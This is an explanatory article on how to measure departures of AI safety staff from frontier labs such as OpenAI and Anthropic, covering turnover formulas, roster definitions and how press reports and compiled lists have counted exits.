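# Tracking how many AI safety staff leave frontier labs, and comparing it with ordinary turnover

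## What attrition means and why safety staff are counted

Since 2024, press reports have said that researchers who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) are quitting the leading AI companies in unusual numbers. The question is whether safety staff leave these frontier labs faster than comparable people leave comparable jobs. Personnel managers and government statisticians have measured attrition, the loss of staff from an employer over time, for decades. Their methods are harder to apply to AI labs, partly because the labs grow so fast and partly because the groups being measured are so small.

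A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Safety staff are employees whose main work is reducing harm from AI systems, and a safety team is a group of them with its own head and remit. These remits vary. OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in December 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its models, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to the Obsolete newsletter's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The company's Superalignment team had a more speculative job, which Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, described as looking for ways to control future systems more capable than all humans combined.

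No frontier lab appears to publish attrition figures for its safety teams, though the labs presumably have them, so outsiders do the counting. When OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, it said it generally keeps individual employment matters private, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Company-wide headcounts do become public, but they don't show whether a particular team is losing its staff. For example, Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing gives a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blog commentary on the document by thezvi.

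People care how many safety staff leave because they take a departure as a clue to what is happening inside the company. Safety staff see unreleased models and internal disputes that the public does not, and Goldman wrote that the OpenAI exits mattered for what they might indicate about how careful the company was being. On September 9, 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic over concern that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the following days, to which AI company chiefs also contributed by calling for a slowdown. But a single resignation provides very little evidence about the rate of departures. If only 5% of a 5,300-person company left each year, about five people would leave in an average week.

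### Quits, dismissals and other exits

Official labour statistics supply the standard vocabulary. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note* uses "separation" for any exit from a payroll and sorts separations into three classes:

- Quits are voluntary exits, with retirements and transfers to another of the employer's locations left out.
- Layoffs and discharges are exits that the employer initiates. Ordinary speech keeps the two apart. In a layoff the employer cuts the job; in a dismissal it removes the person, usually over conduct or performance.
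- Other separations are retirements, deaths, exits because of disability, and those transfers between locations.

Knowing whether someone resigned or was dismissed does not reveal why they left. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports conflicting accounts of why OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October 2026. OpenAI said they had broken policies on handling sensitive information. All three dispute the company's account, and Balesni wrote that he believed it had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They were dismissed in either case, so a count of resignations would miss them, though a count of safety-related exits might well include them.

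Turnover figures can miss a safety team's losses when the people who leave the team stay at the company. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not count a transfer within one location as a separation, even if a safety team loses its most senior member. Obsolete reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, gave up that post and became what he called an "intern" on an OpenAI team that works on healthcare uses of AI. OpenAI has also been moving some safety work out of separate teams and closer to the people who develop its models, according to *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*, an August 2026 article in Tom's Guide. A safety team may therefore disappear from the organisation chart while most of its members stay with the company.

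An attrition rate is the share of a group that leaves the employer in a stated period, for any reason. SHRM, an American association for human resources managers, defines retention as the number of employees present on both the first and last day of a period, divided by the number present on the first. Analysts of AI companies often prefer two-year retention, the share of new hires still with the employer at the end of their second year. The investment firm SignalFire puts this at 80% across all of Anthropic, a figure that TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* repeats.

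Retention and turnover (the personnel manager's usual word for attrition) do not always add up to 100%, because retention leaves out people who both join and leave during the period measured. This matters in a lab that hires heavily. In an example from SHRM, two people leave a department of eight and the employer replaces them, so retention is 75% and turnover is 25%. If the two replacements also leave and the employer fills the posts again, retention is still 75%, because six of the original eight remain, but turnover doubles to 50%.

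In Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys, tenure is the time a worker has spent with their current employer up to the survey date. It is easy to misuse because it measures unfinished stays and ignores changes of role. American managers had a median tenure of 5.7 years in 2024, but the Oregon Employment Department's *Employee Tenure (Still) Averages Four Years* points out that this includes years some of them worked for the same employer before becoming managers. Likewise, an engineer who moves to a safety team after three years at a lab has three years of tenure on her first day there.

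Headcount growth also lowers median tenure. Anthropic's headcount rose more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and the end of September 2026, according to Rai's news report on the company's amended filing, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. At least four in five of its employees had therefore joined within the previous 21 months, so median tenure would have been under two years even if nobody had ever left.

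### Two formulas and a growing firm

Two formulas for an attrition rate are common. One divides all exits in a period by the average headcount over that period. The other starts from a roster of named people employed on a fixed date and divides the number who have since left by the number on the roster. The two give nearly the same result in a firm of constant size with few exits.

These measures give different results in a growing firm. For example, a firm might grow from 100 to 200 people in a year while 15 leave, 12 of them from the original 100 and three of them new hires.

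| Numerator | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 exits | Average headcount, 150 | 10% |
| The 12 leavers from the opening roster | Opening roster, 100 | 12% |
| All 15 exits | Opening headcount, 100 | 15% |

The 15% in the last row is wrong, at least as a share, because three of the people in the numerator were never among the 100 in the denominator. Press reports make this mistake easy because they tend to give a list of everyone who left and one old figure for the size of the team. Employers also use different denominators. The Victorian Public Sector Commission, which oversees public employment in the Australian state of Victoria, notes that organisations calculating retention may use either average headcount or headcount at the start of the period.

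The 10% and the 12% are both correct, and they differ because of the new hires. The opening staff shrank from 100 to 88, averaging 94 over the year, and the 12 who left were nearly 13% of that average. The newcomers grew from none to 112, averaging 56, and the three who left were about 5%. The 10% for the whole firm combines the two groups, and the more the firm hires, the more weight the newcomers have. A company can therefore lower its published rate by hiring, even if its established staff leave as readily as before.

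Using different formulas can distort comparisons between safety staff and the whole company. Suppose a lab bases its company-wide rate on average headcount, while an outsider works out a rate for safety staff from an old list of names. If new hires seldom leave in their first months, the safety rate will tend to be higher in a year of heavy hiring, even when safety staff behave exactly like everyone else. If new hires often quit early, the bias can run the other way. The remedy is to use the same formula for both groups and, if possible, to compare people who joined at about the same time.

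Growth on the scale of the example is ordinary for AI labs. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that OpenAI had grown from 375 employees in February to 770 later the same year, and Anthropic from 85 to 300. Anthropic's more recent fivefold growth makes the choice of denominator matter even more. Its average headcount, taken as the midpoint between the opening and closing figures, is more than three times the opening figure. Dividing every exit since the end of 2024 by the headcount at that date therefore gives a rate more than three times as high as dividing the same exits by the average.

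Even "average headcount" can be calculated in more than one way. The 150 in the example assumes steady hiring. If the firm had 100 staff for eleven months and doubled in the twelfth, the average of its twelve monthly headcounts would be about 108, and the same 15 exits would give a rate of nearly 14%. A roster avoids this problem because its denominator is a fixed set of people whom anyone can check by name, but it leaves out anyone who joined after the date of the list.

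### Converting to a yearly rate

Counts of departures rarely cover exactly twelve months. To compare them, an analyst converts each to an annual attrition rate. If a share *p* of a roster has left after *m* months, the annual rate is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(12/*m*)

The formula calculates annual attrition from the share of staff who stay. If a team of 20 loses three members in nine months, 15% have left and 85% remain. A year is one and a third times as long as nine months, so at the same rate the share remaining after a year would be 0.85 raised to the power 1.33, or about 0.805. Subtracting that from 1 gives an annual attrition rate of about 19.5%.

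Multiplying a nine-month rate of 15% by 12/9 gives an annual rate of 20%, which is close to the formula's result. The two methods differ much more at high rates. If half a team leaves in six months, simple scaling gives an annual rate of 100%, while the formula gives 75% because it assumes that half of the remaining staff leave in the next six months.

The conversion assumes that each person's chance of leaving stays the same from month to month. Exits from a small team often cluster, for example after a reorganisation or a quarrel, so the annual rate can depend heavily on the period chosen. If the three members of the team of 20 had all left in one month, annualising that month alone would give a rate of about 86%. An analyst should therefore fix the dates before looking at who left. In a small team, one exit more or fewer also changes the rate considerably. The annual rate would be 13%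 with two exits in the nine months instead of three, and 26% with four.

The formula applies to the share of a roster that leaves. A rate based on average headcount counts exits per person employed, so simple scaling is the right way to annualize it. If nobody replaced the three leavers, headcount fell from 20 to 17 and averaged about 18.5. The same three exits are then 16.2% of average headcount over nine months, or 21.6% a year, compared with 19.5% a year for the roster.

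The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes "annual average" separation rates that are actually typical monthly rates. It adds up twelve months of separations and divides by the sum of the twelve monthly employment figures. An older edition of the Bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note* describes another method, which divided the year's separations by average employment and so gave roughly the sum of the twelve monthly rates. If separations are a steady 1% of employment each month, the current method gives 1% and the older one gives 12%. Comparing a safety team's yearly attrition with the 1% figure would make the team look about twelve times worse than it should.

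### What a claim of an exodus needs

A claim that safety staff are leaving in unusual numbers requires a roster, a list of exits, a base rate and an interpretation of why people left. The roster must name each person, or nobody can check claims such as the one Goldman reported, that OpenAI's safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16. The list of exits needs a date and a type of separation for each person, so that it excludes internal transfers and includes dismissals.

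The base rate is the attrition rate to expect among comparable staff if nothing unusual were happening, and press coverage usually omits it. Tom's Guide reported that three senior figures had left OpenAI: Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; Johannes Heidecke, who led the Safety Systems team; and Josh Achiam, formerly head of the Mission Alignment team. It said that any one of these exits could be normal turnover at a fast-moving technology company, but that three within weeks were harder to dismiss. That may be right, but checking it would require knowing how many people held such posts and how often their counterparts elsewhere leave.

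A high departure rate does not show why people left, since a team can lose members at twice the base rate because a rival doubled their pay. The OpenAI estimate came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there who had quit in April 2024. He suspected that the others who left shared his view that the company was not ready for the systems it was close to building, but he could not say why each of them had resigned.

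## Deciding who is safety staff and who has left

Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI had gone from about 30 safety staff to about 16, but those figures depend on whom he considered safety staff. Someone using a broader definition could have started with a longer list and calculated a quite different departure rate from the same exits.

No lab appears to publish a list of its safety staff. An outsider has to build one from team membership, job titles, published papers, people's own descriptions of their work or an insider's memory, and each of these sources gives a different list.

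### Building the roster

The simplest rule is to count everyone on a named team, but this includes people whose work has little to do with safety. OpenAI's AGI Readiness team worked on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Until shortly before OpenAI disbanded the team in October 2024, it included an economic research group, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. Economists in that group may not have been working to reduce harm from AI systems. The rule also leaves out people who do safety work on product or research teams.

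Team names can also mislead. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, reported in February that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team. Three months later, Zico Kolter, an OpenAI director, testified in court that the company's safety groups included an "alignment team", according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. An outsider who knew only the names could easily mistake them for the same team.

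Job titles are visible for more people, but labs use the word "safety" loosely. OpenAI has advertised for a Safety Program Manager, who tracks safety reviews before launches and coordinates the research, engineering, product and strategy teams involved. The manager may well be safety staff but is not a safety researcher. In July 2026 Mia Glaese became the company's Vice President of Research and Safety, a new post that put both functions under her, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Searching titles for "safety" would find her, although much of her job is research management. It would miss people with generic titles, such as Research Scientist, the title Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, had when he started at OpenAI.

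A lab's safety papers give names and dates that anyone can check. Obsolete checked four papers from 2019 and 2020 that Brundage had co-authored and found that only five of the 29 OpenAI authors still worked there in October 2024, though the 29 may count some people twice. That is an annual attrition rate of roughly 30% over about five years. It isn't a rate for safety staff, because one of the papers, on the policy implications of the language model GPT-2, includes Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu, who were the lead authors on the model's technical paper.

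An authorship roster also misses staff who don't write papers and recent hires who haven't had time to publish any. The number missed depends on the lab's publication policy. Brundage gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. Tightening such limits would shorten a lab's roster even if nobody left.

People's own accounts of their work, on LinkedIn, personal websites or X, can clarify a vague job title. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, had the title Safety Transparency Lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as saying he led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with each major launch. That work qualifies him for a broad roster of safety staff, but not for a narrow one of researchers.

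People who publicly announce their departure tend to describe their work to a large audience, while colleagues who stay may never describe theirs. A roster based on self-description will therefore include too many leavers and inflate the attrition rate.

Treating someone's reason for leaving as evidence of what their job was is also a mistake. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* (September 2026) names people who left with public warnings, including Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran hardware and robotics at OpenAI, and Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) calls Coxon a former engineer. He left because of safety, but he was not safety staff, and adding him to the exits without adding every other pretraining engineer to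 the roster would distort the departure rate.

An insider can judge colleagues by the work they did rather than by their titles. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI since 2022, and his figures in Fortune (2024) covered only people working on AGI safety. But he had left four months before the magazine published them, and people remember close colleagues better than distant ones. The definition behind a remembered total also gets lost as others repeat it. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported Kokotajlo's figure as around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff", which could mean a much larger group. By contrast, the letter that more than 700 OpenAI employees signed in November 2023 provides names but no indication of who worked on safety.

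### Policy, security and the people at the top

Brundage is a good test case for whether policy researchers belong on the roster. Meyer describes him as a safety researcher, though by the end his job was to think about policies that would prepare OpenAI and society for AGI. He should probably count, because advising executives on whether the company is ready for a dangerous technology is an attempt to reduce harm. A lobbyist whose main task is to win favourable laws for the company should not count, even if both jobs are called "policy".

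Content-safety staff try to stop existing products from giving harmful answers. Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's safety research related to mental health, left about a year after Brundage, according to Gizmodo. She was safety staff under any definition based on harm, but a count of only AGI safety researchers, such as Kokotajlo's, would exclude her.

Security staff are harder to classify. Engineers who stop outsiders from stealing a powerful model reduce harm from AI, but they may have the same job title as engineers who protect the payroll system. Kolter's list of safety groups, as The Verge reports it, includes no security team, so an analyst who counts security engineers as safety staff at one lab cannot compare the result with Kolter's figure for OpenAI.

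Co-founders and executives cause the most trouble because their departures are the most famous. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and also led the Superalignment team with Jan Leike, so he would be on a roster based on teams but not on one based on titles. El Observador leaves him off its list because he did not publicly attribute his resignation to safety. That rule is reasonable for a list of warnings, but his stated reason for leaving is irrelevant to whether he was safety staff.

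The case for including John Schulman, another co-founder, is weaker. Meyer writes that Schulman and Sutskever both left in 2024 to focus more on safe AI, in Schulman's case at Anthropic. If Schulman had to change jobs to concentrate on safety, it was presumably not his main work before. Meyer also links the departure of Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, to the company's changing stance on safety. She often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team, but she oversaw safety work as one part of her job rather than doing it full-time.

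Adding executives to the roster only because they left inflates the departure rate. Suppose eight of 30 safety staff have left, or 27%. If an analyst adds two departed co-founders to both numbers, the rate rises to 10 in 32, or 31%. But if those two were among five executives who oversaw safety work, and the other three are still there, the correct rate is 10 in 35, or 29%.

An analyst should write down the rule for who counts as safety staff before looking at who left, and apply the same rule to those who stayed. The analyst should probably use two rosters, a narrow one of researchers who work on severe risks from advanced AI and a broad one of everyone whose main work is reducing harm. Readers can then see how much the result depends on the definition.

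### What counts as leaving

Someone who leaves to do similar work for a rival has left the company but not the AI industry. For example, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to run its Preparedness team, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

Transfers out of safety work need a separate count. According to *Obsolete*, OpenAI removed Aleksander Madry from a senior safety role in July 2024 and gave his safety responsibilities to another team. The company's attrition rate should exclude a move like this, but a measure of how much experience its safety teams have lost should include it.

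When a lab dissolves a team, it may be unclear whether the members have left safety work at all. OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams repeatedly:

| Team | When it ended | Where the people or the work went | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Both leaders left the company; other teams do some of the research | TNW, The Verge |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | The leader left; the economists joined the chief economist and the rest went to other teams | Obsolete |
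| Mission Alignment | February 2026 | Members took other roles; the leader became "chief futurist" | Ropek |
| Preparedness | July 2026 (OpenAI denies this) | Senior staff in existing teams took over its subjects; the leader moved to research on self-improving AI | TNW |

Sources disagree on how many teams OpenAI has dissolved. In August 2026, TNW called Preparedness the third, but that count left out Mission Alignment, which TNW had listed a month earlier. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, which OpenAI denies. Both agree that senior people in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

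That arrangement matters more for the count than whether the team still exists in name. An analyst who defines safety staff as members of Preparedness and accepts the newspaper's account would count the whole team as having left. Yet on the evidence so far, nobody left the company because of the reorganisation. If the team's biologists are still running the same tests under a different manager, they haven't left safety work either. Scandinaro's new job, studying what happens when AI systems improve themselves, also sounds like safety work.

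The sensible approach is to classify people by the work they do after a reorganisation, but outsiders often cannot find out what that is. Brundage said that OpenAI would distribute his team among other teams, but he gave a specific destination only for the economists. In such cases an analyst can only give a range, by counting everyone of unknown status first as still in safety work and then as having left it.

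Some people are reassigned first and leave later. Josh Achiam led Mission Alignment until February 2026, became chief futurist, and had left OpenAI by August. If the roster is dated January 2026, he is one loss from safety work and should not be counted for both the transfer and the exit. If it is dated March 2026, he might not appear, because a chief futurist is not obviously safety staff. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she left at the end of 2024, after the company had disbanded two safety teams, according to Courthouse News. A count that stopped when AGI Readiness closed that October would have shown her as still employed.

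People on unpaid leave are still employees, so they stay on the roster until their employment ends. Long absences before a resignation also make it hard to date an exit. According to Obsolete, Sutskever never returned to the office after the attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he did not formally leave until May 2024, so his exit could be counted in either year. Outsiders usually learn only the formal date, so it makes sense to use that for everyone.

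Fixed-term contracts and fellowships end on schedule, so their expiry shows little about whether staff are unhappy. OpenAI launched a Safety Fellowship in April 2026 for external researchers. If 12 fellows listed OpenAI as their employer on LinkedIn and moved on when their terms ended, a careless count would include 12 extra departures. The simplest approach is to leave people on fixed terms off the roster and count a fellow who gets a permanent post as a new hire.

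Someone who resigns and returns before the period ends counts as a departure if the analyst counts every resignation, but as retained if the analyst compares staff lists from the start and end of the period. Either method works if the analyst also uses it for the comparison group.

### Gross exits and net change

Even with the definitions settled, the same events can produce several different percentages. For example, a hypothetical safety team starts the year with 30 people. During the year, eight of them leave the company, four others transfer to product work, and six new hires join the team. If all six are still there at the end of the year, the team has 24 members.

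| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Company attrition | 8 ÷ 30 | 27% |
| Loss from safety work | (8 + 4) ÷ 30 | 40% |
| Net fall in team size | (8 + 4 − 6) ÷ 30 | 20% |

Each of these figures is accurate, but the 27% is the one to compare with ordinary turnover, because published turnover rates generally count exits from an employer. The 40% is more useful for judging how much experience the team has lost, and the 20% for judging how many people are left to do the work.

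New hires can hide exits completely. If the company had hired 12 people instead of six, the team would have ended the year with 30 members and no net fall, even though 40% of the original members had left. A lab that responds to reports of departures by saying its safety team is as large as ever may be right, but this doesn't show that few people left.

Transfers cause the opposite error. An outsider who compares an old list of the team with a new one finds 12 names missing, but can't tell from the lists that eight people left the company and four transferred within it. Counting all 12 as exits would give a company attrition rate of 40% instead of 27%.

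Kokotajlo's figures have this ambiguity. If his 16 were all from the original 30, 47% had gone, and the figures do not show how many replacements OpenAI had hired. If the 16 included anyone new, more than 47% of the original group had gone. Fortune's wording suggests the first reading but does not show whether he counted transfers.

Fast hiring can also make it seem that many people have left, even if few have. Obsolete wrote in October 2024 that the people at OpenAI were "mostly different" from those there almost a year earlier, and noted that headcount had grown from 770 to 1,700. Even if none of the 770 had left, newcomers would have made up 55% of the staff.

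### How large the safety teams are

The best public figure for the size of a lab's safety workforce comes from Kolter, who testified in May 2026 in the court case between Elon Musk and Altman. He said that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI. According to The Verge, he described these groups:

- safety systems, which works on guardrails and evaluations;
- preparedness, which handles OpenAI's framework for catastrophic risks;
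- alignment, which helps to train models to act in line with human values;
- model policy, which writes the document setting out how models should behave;
- other teams that carry out investigations.

Palazzolo's organisation chart, *OpenAI*, last updated in July 2026, lists roughly 4,500 employees in total, so safety staff by Kolter's definition were about 4% of the company.

Kolter's 200 included groups that work on current products, while Kokotajlo was talking about AGI safety when he gave the figure of 16, so the two numbers don't show that OpenAI expanded its safety staff twelvefold in two years. Any rate depends heavily on whether the denominator is broad or narrow. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 are 1.5% of 200 people, but they would be 10% of a team of 30.

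Kolter's figure is also a total without names, so nobody can use it to check which of the 200 people are still there. An analyst could divide the number of exits by it to get a rough departure rate, provided the exits were counted using his broad definition. The figure predates the July reorganisation that put safety and research under one executive.

Outside estimates are vaguer. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) gave what she called a rough estimate in March, suggesting that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If such a flight carries about 300 passengers, Kolter's figure of 200 for OpenAI alone would fill two-thirds of the seats, so Olson may have been counting a narrower group.

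There seems to be no official count like Kolter's for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and none for any of the three labs in 2025. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, proposes publishing three other measurements: how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power. It does not propose publishing the size of the safety staff. The company's total headcount is no substitute, because it would fall by less than 1% if 50 safety researchers left.

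## Press reports and compiled lists of departures

Nearly every public count of departures starts with names from the news. Reporters hear about only some exits, depending largely on how well known the person was, what they said when they left and where they went next.

### How a departure becomes news

The person leaving usually announces the departure. In May 2024 Jan Leike wrote "I resigned" on X, and Fortune (2024) reported the post the next day, along with Ilya Sutskever's exit. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 also became known through a post on X, which Hiscott and Hendrycks describe as viral. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, announced her resignation in a *New York Times* essay in February 2026, according to CNN. David Robinson explained his exit in *The Atlantic* that October, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

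Companies announce some exits themselves, at least to their staff. In September 2024, Mira Murati told OpenAI employees in a memo that she was leaving, and Sam Altman followed with a memo about the departures of two more executives, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph. *All the top OpenAI figures who have left* (Bitter, 2024) quotes both memos. People can also announce an exit together with their next job. In early February 2026, Dylan Scandinaro announced that he was leaving Anthropic and would be OpenAI's Head of Preparedness, as VKTR reported.

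Dismissals tend to become public through unnamed sources. The *Wall Street Journal* attributed its report on OpenAI's three dismissals of October 2026 to people familiar with the matter, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The researchers then gave their own accounts on X and released an open letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which The Indian Express describes in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

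All of these routes are more likely to pick up senior people and people with something to say. Even a senior person's exit can take a while to become known. Peter Deng, OpenAI's vice president of product, left in 2024. Bitter cites a press report from that August, but Deng's LinkedIn page still listed him at the company in late September. A junior researcher who leaves quietly for a university may never appear in the press.

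Some staff have also kept quiet for financial reasons. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign lifetime non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity, which was often most of their pay. According to Obsolete, the practice went back to at least 2019 and became public because Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. Employees who signed could still announce that they were leaving, but they had good reason to avoid saying anything newsworthy. The best-known estimate of safety departures is Kokotajlo's, partly because he was free to talk.

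This kind of selection can make safety staff seem more likely to leave than other employees even when they are not. Suppose a lab has 50 safety staff and 1,000 other employees, and a tenth of each group leaves in a year. If reporters cover four of the five safety departures but only ten of the other 100, safety staff will make up 29% of reported departures, although they are less than 5% of the company. Editors do treat a safety departure as a story in its own right. *New York Magazine*, for example, ran a cover feature in 2026 with interviews of prominent people who had quit the labs in protest, according to Zvi.

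### From about 30 to about 16

Kokotajlo's estimate comes from a single interview. On August 26, 2024, Goldman reported him as saying that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 remained. He described the departures as slow, steady and uncoordinated over the year, and thought people were "sort of individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. Goldman named eight people who had left: Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, John Schulman, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. Their exits followed those of Sutskever and Leike in May.

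A fall from 30 to 16 means 14 departures, and Goldman's article lists ten names. Fortune's report from May has three more: Kokotajlo, William Saunders, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking information. Lists that circulated on forums that month add Pavel Izmailov and Ryan Lowe, which makes 15. Kokotajlo's estimate is therefore about the right size, but it is unclear which 14 people he meant. Some of the names are also doubtful, because Schulman may not have been safety staff before he left, and Aschenbrenner did not resign, although Goldman's article attributes the losses to resignations.

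Kokotajlo was in some ways well placed to make the count, because he still had friends at OpenAI who worked on AGI safety. He also knew that after OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, some of its members had moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects. He probably counted them among the 16 who remained, though Goldman does not say so.

He does not seem to have had a staff list, and after April he could learn of exits and new hires only second-hand. He was also not a neutral observer. The week before the article appeared, he and Saunders wrote to a Californian state senator that OpenAI's complaints about an AI safety bill did not seem to be in good faith. This doesn't suggest he made the numbers up, but someone who believes his former colleagues are leaving in despair may remember those who left more easily than those who stayed.

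OpenAI did not respond to Goldman at first. A day later she added a statement from a spokesperson defending the company's safety record, but the parts she quotes neither dispute the figures nor offer others. This is weak evidence that the estimate was not wildly wrong. A company with a much better number would have had a reason to publish it, but OpenAI says little about staffing in any case.

Both of Kokotajlo's numbers are approximate, and rounding makes a large difference in a group this small. If "about 30" means 28 to 32 and "about 16" means 15 to 17, the share who had left could be anywhere from 39% to 53%.

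### How the figure changed in repetition

Goldman wrote "nearly half", which fairly describes 14 out of 30. In September 2024, Fortune reported that half of the company's AI safety staff had left, still attributing the figure to Kokotajlo. A month later, Meyer wrote in Fortune that it "had become clear" that around half of the safety-focused staff had left, in a sentence that did not mention Kokotajlo. Also in October, Obsolete cited Fortune for the claim that more than half of the employees focused on AGI safety had left. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) returned to "nearly half" and again attributed the figure to Kokotajlo.

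Writers also changed the group Kokotajlo was talking about, which distorts a departure rate more than the difference between 47% and 50%. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* refers first to researchers on the safety of AGI and ASI (artificial superintelligence), and in the next paragraph just to the company's safety researchers. Tech.co's *Half of OpenAI’s Safety Team Quit as Concerns Over AGI Mount* reports that 14 members of the Superalignment team had left and 16 remained, but OpenAI had dissolved that team in May, so nobody could have been left on it in August. The article also describes Kokotajlo as a former member of the team, though he had been a governance researcher.

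Windows Central also gives the figure as a share of the Superalignment team, almost half in its summary and more than half in the body of the article. It says Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI only until early 2023, but he resigned in April 2024, as both Goldman and Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* report. If he had left in early 2023, he would have been gone for about a year before the exodus he described began, and his estimate would be worth much less.

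By early 2025, at least eight articles had included some version of the figure. All of them rely on what Kokotajlo recalled in one interview, so their agreement doesn't make the figure more reliable. Anyone who uses it should cite Goldman's article, give both numbers, specify that they cover only AGI safety staff, and attribute them to Kokotajlo.

### The departures of February 2026

Several departures became public in the second week of February 2026, and the press treated them as one story. CNN described a wave of researchers and executives raising the alarm as they left. In *AI safety shake-up*, Barrett (2026) wrote that researchers responsible for building safety guardrails had publicly quit leading labs.

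CNN's article covers at least ten recent exits from three companies. At least seven were at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, where two co-founders quit within 24 hours of each other and at least five other employees left. CNN could not establish why the co-founders had left, and it gives no reasons for the other exits. Musk said that a reorganisation had "required parting ways with some people", so some of these exits may have been layoffs. CNN also describes the public backlash against xAI's chatbot, Grok, over sexual images and antisemitic comments, but it reports no evidence linking the backlash to the resignations.

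Among the other three, Hitzig objected to OpenAI's advertising strategy, and CNN does not say that she worked on safety. OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, and said the decision was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, warned in a public letter that "the world is in peril" but did not say why he was leaving. On this evidence, perhaps two of the ten were safety staff, and only one of those two had resigned.

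CNN's article also omits Scandinaro, a safety researcher who left Anthropic the same month to run safety work at a rival. Any count of the company's safety departures should include him, but his move does not fit a story about people issuing warnings. VKTR mentioned him, along with Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur, who also left Anthropic early in 2026. Mehta and Neyshabur both said they wanted to start something new.

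Some press reports also gave departing staff more senior titles than they held. NDTV's headline, *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*, overstated Sharma's role, although the article's first sentence correctly gave it as head of the safeguards research team. Anthropic told CNN that Sharma was not its head of safety and did not run its broader safeguards. Eight months later, Kommersant called Robinson the head of OpenAI's safety department, although by his own account he led the writing of the company's safety reports. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed that month, wrote that he learned of the company's loss of trust in a meeting with its head of safety, who was presumably not Robinson.

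An inflated title can put someone who would not otherwise qualify on a list of departing leaders, and it makes the team look as though it has lost its most senior member. The number of exits stays the same.

Journalists can report a cluster of exits without implying that they share a cause. *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (Axios, June 2026) distinguished between several moves among AI companies. It described Noam Shazeer and John Jumper as real defections from one lab to another, attributed Nvidia's hiring of the team behind the start-up Essential AI to the expected consolidation of small companies, and said that Zoph's second departure from OpenAI remained unexplained.

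### Lists that people compile

Many lists of departures are only news stories in a different format. Bitter's article is a slideshow of ten leaders who had left OpenAI since the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board of directors rather than the staff, so an attrition rate would not include them. Deng ran products. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder, wrote that his exit was not the result of "any particular event, issue or drama". Leike and Sutskever led a safety team, and Schulman is a borderline case. The slideshow is a reasonable guide to famous people who had left OpenAI, but counting all ten as safety exits would overstate the number of such exits at least threefold.

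Forum users have compiled lists of departures among safety staff only, and the totals depend on small decisions about whom to include. In May 2024 one writer adapted another person's list of recent OpenAI safety departures, removing Cullen O'Keefe because he had worked on policy and legal questions and adding Ryan Lowe, for a total of seven names. Another forum user included both men and counted eight. The first writer also had to correct the post because it originally listed Miles Brundage as having left OpenAI, though he did not resign until five months later.

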